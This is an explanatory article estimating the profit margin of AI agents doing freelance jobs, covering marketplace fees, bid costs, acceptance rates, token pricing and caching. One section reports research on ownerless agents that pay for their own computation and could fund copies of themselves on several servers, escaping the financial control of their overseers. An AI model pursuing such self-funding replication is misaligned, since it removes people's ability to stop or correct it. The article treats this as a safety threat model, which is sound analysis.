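# Inference cost, freelance rates and the profit margin of AI agents

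## What is the profit margin of an AI agent that does freelance work?

Freelance work is work that a client buys by the job or by the hour from someone who is not an employee. Much of it is sold through online marketplaces, where clients post jobs such as a logo or a small website and workers compete for them. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools (a browser, files, a command line), which lets it take a job from the brief to a finished file.

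An AI agent's profit margin on a freelance job is what remains of the client's payment after the cost of winning the job, doing it and collecting the money, and after the cost of other jobs that ended in rejection. The agent sells its work at prices set by human workers, who charge for their time, but its own main expense is computation, which can cost very little. Accountants often state margins as percentages, but dollars per accepted job are more convenient for an agent because its computing bill is also in dollars.

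### From posting to payout

An agent seeking a fixed-price job on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, spends money before it earns any. Clients post job descriptions, and workers answer with proposals, which they pay for in Connects, a virtual currency that Upwork sells for $0.15 each. Each job post shows how many Connects a proposal needs, though replying to a client's invitation uses none. Workers pay for losing bids as well as winning ones, and Upwork's *About Connects* warns that there is no guarantee the client will even open a proposal. The agent also has to pay for the computation it uses to read posts and write bids.

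If the client picks the proposal, the two sides have a contract at an agreed price, and the client must fund the job up front. The agent then does the work, which accounts for most of its computing bill. After the agent submits the deliverable, the client has 14 days to respond. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* lists the client's options. The client can approve the work and release all or part of the money, request changes, which restarts the review period when the worker resubmits, or ask for a refund, which the worker has seven days to accept or dispute. If the client does nothing, the payment is released automatically. After a further five-day security hold, the worker can withdraw the money, minus a service fee of 0% to 15% that Upwork sets for each contract and returns if the client gets a refund.

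An agent therefore pays for computation straight away and may wait 19 days after submission for the client's money. A client who never opens the file still pays, but one who opens it and finds the wrong thing may withhold payment. The agent can dispute this, but Upwork advises freelancers to stick to the agreed scope if they want protection, and work that misses the brief is hard to defend.

### Tokens, attempts and acceptance

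Inference means running a trained model. Providers charge for it by the token, which is a word or part of one. They generally charge much less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output), so *Efficient Agents* (2025) calculates the two costs separately. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) multiplies recorded token counts by the peak list prices of 23 September 2026 for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those prices were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, so a run that read 35 million tokens and wrote one million would cost about $50. Input can exceed output by this much because an agent typically sends the growing record of the job back to the model at every step. Providers often discount input that they already hold in a cache.

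An attempt is one full run at a job, ending when the agent produces a deliverable or gives up. C is the inference cost of one attempt.

The acceptance rate, p, is the share of jobs taken on for which the client accepts and pays for the work. Its closest counterpart in research is the automation rate of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the briefs and input files of real freelance projects. Evaluators compared each result with the human professional's deliverable and judged whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

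The benchmark result is only a stand-in for p. Some real clients never check the work, and others ask for a fix where an evaluator would fail it, so the benchmark may be too strict. But it leaves out projects that require interaction with the client, on which an agent could well do worse.

### The formula

Start with the contract price, P. The marketplace keeps a share f of it, so (1 − f)P reaches the worker. Subtract R, the cost of the changes the client asks for and of any human checking, counted per accepted job. What remains has to cover the costs that the agent bears whether or not the client likes the result. One is C, the inference cost of the attempt. The other is w, the spending on bids and proposals per contract won, with the losing bids included. When rejected work earns nothing, the net margin per accepted job is:

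M = (1 − f)P − R − (C + w)/p

Dividing by p accounts for the cost of rejected jobs. If clients accept one job in five, p is 1/5, and the agent spends C + w on each of five jobs for every one that brings in money. The fee for that job must therefore cover 5(C + w), which equals (C + w)/p.

Research on language models uses a similar fraction called cost-of-pass. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected cost of one attempt at a problem divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds one time in five, a model needs five on average to get its first correct answer. A freelance client who has rejected a deliverable usually won't review four more, so the agent has to win a contract with another client before it can try again. The fraction therefore includes w as well as C.

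The freelance version also needs a weaker assumption. Suppose one agent has a 16% chance of succeeding at every job, while another always succeeds at 16 kinds of job in a hundred and always fails at the other 84. Retrying would help the first agent but not the second, whose cost-of-pass is infinite on the jobs it always fails. Yet if both take jobs as they come, at the same cost per attempt, they make the same profit over a year on average.

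R is outside the fraction only because it is already defined per accepted job. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each deliverable before it goes out, and clients accept 16% of them, checking adds $62.50 ($10 / 0.16) to R, not $10.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. The contract price is $200, which is also the median cost of a project in the Remote Labor Index. The platform fee is 10%, revisions and review cost $10 per accepted job, an attempt costs $50 in inference, winning a contract costs $5, and clients accept 16% of the work. Over 100 jobs the accounts look like this:

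| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments for 16 accepted jobs at $200 | $3,200 |
| Platform fee at 10% | −$320 |
| Revisions and review, 16 jobs at $10 | −$160 |
| Inference, 100 attempts at $50 | −$5,000 |
| Winning contracts, 100 at $5 | −$500 |
| Result over 100 jobs | −$2,780 |
| Result per accepted job (M) | −$173.75 |

The formula gives the same answer, 180 − 10 − 55/0.16 = −173.75. An accepted job on its own makes a $115 profit, since it brings in $170 after the fee and revisions and costs $55 for inference and bids. But the 84 rejected jobs cost much more than the total profit from the accepted ones.

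The agent breaks even when M is zero. At the assumed costs, p would have to reach 55/170, or about 0.32, roughly double the assumed rate. If p stays at 0.16, spending per attempt would have to fall to 0.16 × 170 − 5, or about $22, less than half the assumed cost. The agent could therefore become profitable through cheaper tokens, greater reliability, or a smaller improvement in both.

The example overstates the loss by counting every rejected job as worth nothing. Upwork clients can release part of the money, and some would do so for flawed but usable work. If rejected jobs brought in $20 each on average, the loss per accepted job would shrink to about $79. The example also excludes losses from bad reviews, which could make the next contract harder to win.

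### A firm's margin and an agent's own

A firm that runs an agent can hold the marketplace account in its own name and have staff read the deliverables. It can also carry losses for a year if it expects better models. The profit goes to the firm's owners, who can switch the agent off when they like.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse agents whose earnings no person controls and which would pay for their own operation without a human sponsor. Such an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to use a bank, so they expect it to rely on a cryptocurrency wallet. To break even, its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, must at least cover inference, outside tools, cloud hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Because hosting costs money even in a week without an accepted job, a positive M is necessary but not sufficient for such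 an agent to break even.

The agent would also need a reserve. Suppose p were 0.4 and everything else in the example stayed the same. M would be $32.50, but any given run of five jobs would still have about an 8% chance of ending in five rejections, at a cost of $275. A firm could absorb that loss, but it would exceed the funds of an agent with $200 in its wallet.

The two cases may overlap. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a private wallet for its running costs and, above some threshold, passes a fraction of the surplus to its developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent agents, since developers have a financial incentive to build them.

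AI safety researchers ask about the agent without an owner because money is one of the plainer controls people have over such software, since whoever pays for the computation can stop paying. An agent that earns more than it spends is free of that control, and it could use the surplus to buy computation that no person has approved, including servers for more copies of itself. Qu and colleagues argue that copies spread over several hosts become hard to remove once new ones start up faster than people take them down. They note that even a profitable agent stops if it runs on a single server and someone shuts that server down. They also concede that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, but argue that an agent need not be good at work in general, since a profit in one narrow line of jobs would be enough. Whether any line of jobs is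 that profitable depends on M, which is affected by prices and failure rates as much as by what the agent can do at its best.

### Why token cost against wages is not a margin

Comparing what a model costs to run on a task with what a person would earn for doing it is a popular shortcut that can make a loss look like a profit. In the example above, the client pays four times the inference cost of an attempt, but the agent loses $173.75 per accepted job.

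*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own work. On the subset analysed, an expert's time cost $361 per task on average, and GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which implies a model cost of about 76 cents. Reviewing the model's output took an expert 109 minutes, or $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the draft and redoes the task whenever the draft falls short, the work is 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do it alone. If the expert keeps generating and reviewing drafts until one passes, it is 1.63 times cheaper.

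Part of that collapse comes from assuming that the expert must redo a failed draft from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) relaxes this assumption and recalculates in minutes instead of dollars. With one try, the speed-up ranges from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how much repair the failed drafts need. Even the top of that range is far below the 90-fold speed-up from comparing GPT-5's working time with the expert's, because review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need for the whole task.

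Another limitation is that these figures measure what an employer might save on wages, not what a seller would keep. For example, suppose a seller charges the full $361, pays a 10% fee and has an expert review drafts at GDPval's cost until one passes. The seller would keep about $102 before the cost of winning the contract. That is a decent margin, but much smaller than 474-fold cheaper labour would suggest.

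Some estimates account for failure and review but do not calculate a profit margin. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a back-of-the-envelope model on a discussion forum, multiplies the cost of an attempt by the expected number of attempts and adds the cost of human oversight. It estimates that an eight-hour task costs $597 with an agent and $1,200 with a person. The Remote Labor Index's "dollars earned" measure adds up the prices of the projects an agent completed but does not subtract the cost of computation. Qu and colleagues say the lack of benchmarks that measure both revenue and cost makes it harder to judge whether agents could support themselves.

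Stakenborg's figure of $1,200 for the eight-hour task assumes a rate of $150 an hour, the full cost of employing a skilled worker. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $633 and took 28.9 hours on average, or about $22 an hour. At that rate the eight-hour task would sell for around $175, and an agent that spent $597 on it would lose more than $400.

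## What do clients pay, and how much of it reaches the worker?

The average of about $22 an hour covers projects with very different prices. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, while the most expensive cost $22,500, about 16% of the benchmark's total value of $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Completion times also vary widely, with a median of 11.5 hours, a mean of 28.9 and a maximum of 450.

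If project prices were exactly log-normal with the same median and mean, about 18% of projects would be priced below $50 and 14% above $1,000. An agent that takes jobs as they come would therefore probably receive mostly small payments and an occasional large one.

### Where the benchmark's prices come from

Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), gives a mean project price of $632.60. Dividing the total of $143,991 by the benchmark's 240 projects gives only $600, probably because some prices are missing. Mazeika and colleagues have prices for only 95% of the projects, or about 228, and leave the others out of any calculation that needs a price. Dividing the total by 228 gives about $631.50, within roughly a dollar of the stated mean. The higher figure is better to use because the lower one treats about a dozen unpriced projects as free.

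The professionals who did the work reported its price, either as the amount they had earned or as their estimate of a fair price for redoing it from scratch. It isn't clear whether "earned" means before or after the platform's fee. If a freelancer took home $200 after a 10% fee, the client had agreed to pay about $222.

The prices could be too low for today's market, because Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation and many of the projects are several years old. They could also be too high, because the average benchmark project paid more than twice what the freelancers recruited for the benchmark had averaged on Upwork, both per job and per hour. Those 358 freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 there over 89 jobs and 2,341 hours, or about $262 per job and $10 an hour. Freelancers asked for samples of past work may well have offered their larger and better-paid projects,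 and some of the benchmark's projects came from outside Upwork.

### What the work pays per hour

Using the lower mean price of $600 reduces the average from about $22 an hour to $20.76. Dividing the median price by the median time gives $17.39. These hourly rates are approximate because prices are available for 95% of projects and completion times for 84%, so the price and time figures cover slightly different sets of jobs.

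Prices on Freelancer.com, another large marketplace, are lower on average. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study that uses the platform's internal data, puts the average payment for a completed job at $334 in fiscal 2024. It also reports that, after the release of ChatGPT, bids averaged $143 on fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, the most common range on the platform.

Workers in many countries compete for the same jobs. Before ChatGPT, 36% of the workers bidding for these coding jobs were in India and 13% in Pakistan, while fewer than 4% were in the United States. An agent therefore has to match the prices that workers in countries with much lower wages accept, so a comparison with American salaries makes its potential revenue look far too high.

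Upwork workers also post an hourly rate on their profiles. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 of these workers and found that posted rates vary much more between workers than over time for any one worker. The $22 average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular worker charges. A posted rate is also only an asking price, and 61% of the contracts in the study were for a fixed price instead.

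Fixed-price work suits an agent better than hourly work, because an agent paid by the hour earns less the faster it finishes. At $22 an hour, a person who spends 11.5 hours on a job bills $253, while an agent that finishes the same job in half an hour could honestly bill only $11.

### Platform fees

Upwork shows workers its variable fee before they send a proposal and does not change it once the contract begins. For this fee, 10% is a reasonable central assumption. Upwork charged all freelancers a flat 10% from May 2023 until it introduced the variable fee, and its *Fiverr Fee Calculator* still uses 10% to estimate take-home pay. Freelancers who work for Upwork's large corporate clients also typically pay 10%.

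Upwork also charges clients a fee, which on its free client plan is up to 7.99% of every payment. A client who agrees to a $200 contract may spend $215.98. The worker receives $180 after a 10% fee, or 83% of what the client spent.

Fiverr, where workers list services for clients to order, takes more from the worker. According to Fiverr's *Your earnings page*, a worker keeps 80% of the purchase amount and of any extras and tips, so the worker earns $160 from a $200 order.

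On fixed-price projects, Freelancer.com charges the worker 10% or $5, whichever is greater. The $5 minimum applies only to projects under $50, and on a $30 job it is nearly 17% of the price. The client pays a fee of 3% or $3, whichever is greater.

The timing of Freelancer.com's fee is a bigger problem for an unreliable agent. The platform charges it when the worker accepts the contract, not when the client pays. A worker whose deliverable the client later rejects has already paid, and unless Freelancer.com refunds the fee, it becomes another cost of failed jobs. In the formula for the net margin, fP then belongs inside the fraction with C and w:

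M = P − R − (C + w + fP)/p

In the earlier example of a $200 job with a 16% acceptance rate, this change raises the loss per accepted job from $173.75 to $278.75. The fee is still $20 per contract, but the agent pays it on about six contracts for every one that earns money. The break-even acceptance rate rises from about 32% to 39%.

Freelancer.com gives workers some protection against rejection. *Making Talk Cheap* notes that payment requires "satisfactory" work but does not depend on meeting a quality threshold, so flawed work may still earn money. If the client and worker cannot agree, either can take the dispute to arbitration, which costs each party $5 or 5%, whichever is greater. The winner gets the fee back, and a party that doesn't pay it in time loses the dispute.

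### The cost of winning a contract

Each bid costs little, but most bids lose. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The average job attracted 51 bids. The average bidder made 20.5 bids in these categories and won 0.11 contracts, or one for every 186 bids.

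The odds of being hired are worse than one in 51 because many clients hire nobody. At 0.11 contracts per bidder, the 282,789 bidders won about 31,000 contracts from 114,000 posted jobs, so around 27% of the posts led to a hire.

At the time, Freelancer.com's Plus plan cost $8.95 a month and allowed up to 100 bids, or about nine cents a bid. At one win per 186 bids, w is about $17 per contract. The average bidder would need almost two months to win a contract on this plan, and about two and a half years on the free plan, which allowed six bids a month.

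Computation adds little to this. If the agent reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 for each bid, the computation for one bid costs about half a cent at the DeepSeek prices given earlier, and for 186 bids about $1.

Writing better proposals probably won't improve the odds much. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Cui and colleagues found that access to it raised the chance of a callback, where the client starts a private conversation, by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust. After the tool arrived, the correlation between well-tailored proposals and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Clients seem to have relied less on proposals once good ones were easy to produce, and more on reputation, which a new agent account doesn't have.

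Competition has also grown. In the coding jobs covered by *Making Talk Cheap*, applications per job roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release, from 29 to 62, and each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level. Agents that can bid with almost no labour would increase competition further.

Upwork's bidding costs are harder to estimate. SnipeWork's *How Upwork Connects Work in 2026* (2026), a commercial blog post, puts a typical application at six Connects, or $0.90. Around 2019, an interviewee told Entrepreneur that many Upwork jobs received 50 to 100 proposals. If each of those jobs went to one applicant, freelancers would spend an average of $45 to $90 on proposals per contract won, at today's price. At Freelancer.com's rate of one win in 186 bids, they would spend $167. However, Upwork's charge for each proposal should discourage casual bidding and improve the odds.

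The $45 figure is therefore a rough guess, but it fits one other piece of evidence. GigRadar (2026), a company that writes for agencies selling through Upwork, claims that the platform costs them closer to a third of their revenue than the 10% most of them quote. On a $200 job, a $20 fee and $45 of proposals come to 32.5%. The match could be a coincidence, because GigRadar has a commercial interest in the subject and its agencies may do larger jobs.

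Experienced workers who get invitations from clients can pay much less. New freelancers get 40 free Connects when they register, enough for about six proposals by SnipeWork's figure. Upwork's *Connects Calculator* suggests starting with 200 to 1,000, which cost $30 to $150. Upwork requires some new freelancers to buy Connects or a paid membership before they can send any proposal, even in reply to an invitation.

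At an acceptance rate of 16%, spending $17 to win each contract works out to $106 per accepted job, and spending $45 works out to $281, more than the price of a $200 job. The earlier example used a w of $5, which would suit an agent that gets many of its jobs through invitations. Raising w to $17 increases the loss per accepted job in that example from $173.75 to $248.75.

### Holds and withdrawals

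Payment delays do not change M, but they increase the reserve that an agent needs. Fiverr holds a worker's money for 14 days after an order is complete, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service. Wise's *How to Get Paid by International Clients* gives seven days for top sellers. Eligible workers can pay Fiverr a 1% fee to skip the wait. Paying 1% to receive money two weeks early is like borrowing at about 26% a year, but it might still be worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise run out of money for computation.

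Withdrawal charges are small if the worker lets earnings build up. Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods* lists no fee for PayPal, $1 for a bank transfer and $3 for a Payoneer account. Freelancer.com charges $1 for most methods and $25 for an international wire, with a minimum withdrawal of $50 after fees. A worker there who has earned only $45 from a single $50 job cannot withdraw it yet.

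Fiverr warns that payout providers may also charge for currency conversion. An agent could avoid this cost more easily than a freelancer in India or Pakistan, because it can pay for computation in dollars.

Identity checks could be a bigger obstacle than any of these charges. Fiverr requires a person withdrawing money to be at least 18 and to enter a code sent to a registered phone. It may permanently disable accounts that share a payout method, and it holds a disabled account's balance for 90 days. A firm that runs one agent can meet these requirements, but an agent without an owner would need a person's help, and its copies could not safely share one payout account.

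### Marketplaces built for agents

Some newer marketplaces avoid this problem by letting agents register, bid and collect payment through software. Most of the available figures come from *Comparing 5 AI Agent Freelance Marketplaces in 2026* (2026), a post on the blog of dealwork.ai, which is one of the five marketplaces and the one the post recommends most. The post's unnamed author claims to have worked as an AI agent on these platforms in March and April 2026. The figures therefore need to be checked before they can be treated as evidence of what agents earn.

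According to the post, dealwork.ai takes a 3% fee on contracts between agents and has jobs from $0.10 to more than $50. Toku takes 15%, and its jobs typically have budgets of $3 to $50. ClawGig takes 10% on jobs of $5 to $100 and pays in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. An agent could receive USDC in its own wallet, which would suit the ownerless agents that Qu and colleagues describe.

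The lower fees do not make up for the lower prices. The post describes Toku jobs with a $15 budget going to bids of $4 or $5. After the 15% fee, a $5 job leaves $4.25. At an acceptance rate of 16%, the agent could spend at most 68 cents per attempt without losing money, before counting the cost of bids or revisions. When most bidders are agents with similar costs, human workers' rates no longer keep prices high.

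The post gives no transaction totals for any of the five marketplaces, and it warns of buyers who create contracts and never fund them. Counting public listings would not show how much agents earn either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined 779 listings on RentAHuman, a bounty site where some listings carry an agent or bot label. About half of the listings showed applications, but the public data did not show whether anyone had submitted work or been paid.

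### What a worker keeps from three typical jobs

The table below is calculated from the fees and bidding costs above. It assumes the client accepts the work, and it excludes withdrawal charges and tax. At Upwork's maximum fee of 15%, the worker would keep $2.50 less on the $50 job, $10 less on the $200 job and $50 less on the $1,000 job. The Fiverr figures assume clients find the worker's listing without paid promotion, which may not happen for a new seller. The table uses the same bidding costs for every job size, although Upwork tends to require more Connects for larger projects.

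| Platform and costs | $50 job | $200 job | $1,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork, 10% fee, invited by the client | $45 | $180 | $900 |
| Upwork, 10% fee, $45 of proposals | $0 | $135 | $855 |
| Fiverr, 20% fee | $40 | $160 | $800 |
| Freelancer.com, 10% fee, $17 of bids | $28 | $163 | $883 |

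## What does one attempt at a job cost in inference?

After fees and bids, a $200 job leaves the worker between $135 and $180. The number of attempts an agent can afford with that money depends on C, the inference cost of one attempt. For a job of 200 steps at late-2026 prices, C ranges from about 50 cents with a cheap open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to about $17 with a leading commercial one. At least half of C is spent on text the model has already read.

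### Why input grows faster than the number of steps

An agent resends the growing record of a job at every step because a language model retains no information between requests. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory, runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the record, and sends the record back to the model.

Suppose the first request contains S tokens, each step adds g tokens to the record, and the job takes n steps. The model then reads:

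total input = nS + g × n(n − 1)/2

The first term covers the opening material, which the model rereads at every step. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because a file opened at step 10 is still being reread at step 200.

An illustrative job opens with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and client files. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the tool definitions that let its Claude models operate a desktop alone add about 4,500 tokens. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500, so g is 2,000. After 200 steps the model has read 43.8 million tokens and written 100,000, and the last request alone contains 418,000. A job of 400 steps would require 167.6 million tokens of input, almost four times as much.

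That is 438 tokens read for each one written, which is close to the ratio in ordinary use. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined 3.1 million requests by coding agents at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In the median request, the agent sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

### What caching saves

The discount for cached input applies when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. This suits agents well, because each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate an agent's bill from four token counts, each with its own price:

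C = uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price

The table below applies this formula to the 200-step job. It assumes that each request reads the whole previous request from the cache, so 43.4 million of the 43.8 million input tokens are cache reads. Prices are per million tokens. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times the input price to write text into the cache for five minutes. For DeepSeek, the off-peak dollar rates come from Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, and TechNode (2026) reports that peak rates are twice as high.

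| Model | Input / cache read / output | Date of prices | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (frontier) | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | 13 November 2026 | $354.40 | $16.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (cheaper) | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | 13 November 2026 | $88.60 | $6.38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight), peak hours | $0.30 / $0.006 / $1.20 | 19 October 2026 | $13.26 | $0.51 |

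The dates matter because list prices change quickly. OpenAI cut one small model's price by 80% in July 2026 (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026), and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a Google model whose price was due to double at the end of November.

Caching cuts the Fable 5.2 bill by 95%, but cache reads still account for 51% of what remains. Real agents show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents that repair bugs, cache reads made up 96% of the input to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of running an older Claude model on 500 programming problems. Cache reads were the largest expense at every stage, from planning to final checks.

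The advertised input and output prices are therefore a poor guide to an agent's bill. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, but at $0.40 per million cached tokens instead of $0.20. The 200-step job would cost $25.53 on GPT-6.2 Astra, about 50% more than on Fable 5.2. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reported that OpenAI cut the input and output prices by 20% and the cached input price by 60% when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with this model. Those cuts more than halve the cost of the job, before any surcharge for long prompts.

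Caches also expire, which matters for jobs with long pauses. If a 3D render takes ten minutes at step 100, Fable 5.2's five-minute cache expires, and processing the record again costs $2.18 instead of about six cents. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price, which would add about $2.50 to the whole job but save money if there were two such interruptions. If a client asks for a change the next day, the cache will have expired too, and reloading the full record would cost about $4 before the agent had changed anything.

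### Shorter records, harder thinking and parallel work

Shortening the record can cut tokens by much more than it cuts the bill. If the scaffold replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary after every 50 steps, total input falls by 64%, but the Fable 5.2 bill falls by only 24%, to $12.73. Most of the tokens removed were cheap cache reads, and the model has to write the summaries at the much higher output price. The saving would disappear if the agent needed about 65 extra steps to recover details that the summaries left out. Agarwal and colleagues cite a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

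Shortening the record saves more money when it removes a large file that the agent needs only once. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper takes up 125,000 tokens. On Fable 5.2, storing it costs $1.25, and leaving it in the record for another 150 steps costs $3.75 more.

It also saves money where providers charge extra for long requests. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much for any request over 100,000 tokens. In the example, the record passes that limit at step 42, and the job costs $2.50 instead of the 54 cents it would cost at the lower rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists double rates for that model's input and cached text above 272,000 tokens.

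The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and providers bill this text as output. If a higher setting added 1,500 tokens of reasoning at each step and the scaffold kept them in the record, the Fable 5.2 job would cost $37.75. To get back to $16.86, the agent would have to finish in about 107 steps instead of 200. Better planning could achieve that by avoiding wrong turns, but using more tokens doesn't reliably improve the work. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

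Using several agents at once can raise or lower the cost. Four agents that each do 50 of the 200 steps have short records, so the total falls to $11.39. If each needs 25 extra steps to learn the files and coordinate with the others, the total rises to $18.23. Having four agents each attempt the whole job would cost four times as much as using one, or about $67.

Discounts for slow service are hard for an agent to use. Anthropic takes 50% off requests sent in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours. But an agent cannot send each request until it has the reply to the previous one, so a 200-step job would take almost 17 days if every reply took two hours.

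### Measured costs per task

The best public record of what agents spend is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents through the same benchmarks and publishes the cost. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later broke down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark:

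| Benchmark | Kind of task | Median cost per task | Range between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | $3.26 | $0.08 to $32.00 |
| CoreBench Hard | Reproducing published research | $1.47 | $0.05 to $11.33 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | $1.03 | under $0.01 to $9.62 |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | $0.92 | $0.02 to $5.37 |
| GAIA | General research questions | $0.85 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
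| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.44 | $0.01 to $3.61 |
| USACO | Programming contests | $0.18 | under $0.01 to $0.90 |

The ranges compare agents' average costs, so the spread comes from differences in models, settings and scaffolds. The agent with the highest average cost on SWE-bench used Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive 2025 model, at a high effort setting. The cheapest used DeepSeek R1 and cost one four-hundredth as much.

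Some of the published figures are wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 runs from the token logs. In the median case the published cost matched theirs, but the largest discrepancy was a factor of 11.7, apparently because the logs counted cached tokens twice. One run listed at $1,789.67 came out at $180.13. Another group of runs was priced from an old OpenAI price list, which made them look five times as expensive as they would be at later rates. After the corrections, SWE-bench attempts still averaged about $3.31, so the errors affect the extremes of the table more than its medians.

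Spending more did not clearly improve results in Srinivasan and Menzies' SWE-bench data. The highest-scoring run cost about $3.56 per task. Another run cost $0.71 per task and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but with only 48 tasks, the researchers could not rule out chance.

A single agent's cost also varies greatly from task to task. Bai and colleagues averaged token use over eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the most expensive problem took about seven million more tokens than the cheapest. Across four runs at the same problem, the most expensive run typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly or moderately with the actual counts and were consistently too low. An agent that bids a fixed price based on its own cost estimate will therefore tend to bid too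 little.

A client's brief can also raise the cost if it lacks a full specification. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification of a coding task with a plain description of the problem increased token use by 29.7%. Many freelance briefs are probably closer to the plain description.

Failed attempts tend to be the most expensive. *Beyond Accuracy* found that failed repairs cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent. Srinivasan and Menzies found a similar pattern across tasks: an attempt cost $4.38 on tasks solved in fewer than 30% of runs, against $2.59 on tasks of medium difficulty. Agents can't reliably recognise a hopeless job, so they keep searching and retrying.

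This matters for the margin because C is an average over all attempts, most of which may fail. If a successful attempt costs $10, a failed one costs $20 and clients accept 16% of the work, C is $18.40. A seller who budgets from the successful jobs alone would underestimate C by almost half.

An attempt at a typical freelance job probably costs more than the tasks in the table. Programmers can fix most SWE-bench bugs in under an hour, while the median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, and those projects also involve screenshots, large files and visual checks. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which gives only an upper limit on the average. The earlier worked example assumed $50 per attempt, enough for about three 200-step runs on Fable 5.2. That is a cautious estimate for a single agent and a more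 realistic one for a team of agents that checks its own work.

### What the token bill leaves out

Freelance work often needs a computer with professional software as well as a model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes recent tests on the Remote Labor Index in which each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 applications, running on a virtual machine (a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer). The agent could work for up to 24 hours and use an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), when a task needed one. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The reviewer's token use and each round of changes add to C.

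Renting the machine an agent runs on can cost more than the tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $0.48 per 20 minutes for a container, a lightweight kind of virtual machine, with 16 GB of memory. At that price a five-hour job would cost $7.20, more than the $6.38 for its tokens on Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic charged $0.08 an hour to run an agent on its managed service, or $0.40 for the same job, and did not charge for time the agent was idle. Neither price includes a GPU. Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, a three-hour render would add $6 and a full day would add $48.

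Software licences may cost nothing, because the applications the Center for AI Safety names, such as Blender for 3D work and GIMP for images, are free. An agent would need a paid licence if a client insisted on files from a commercial program. A monthly subscription is a fixed cost, so it adds the most to the cost of each job when an agent wins few jobs of that kind.

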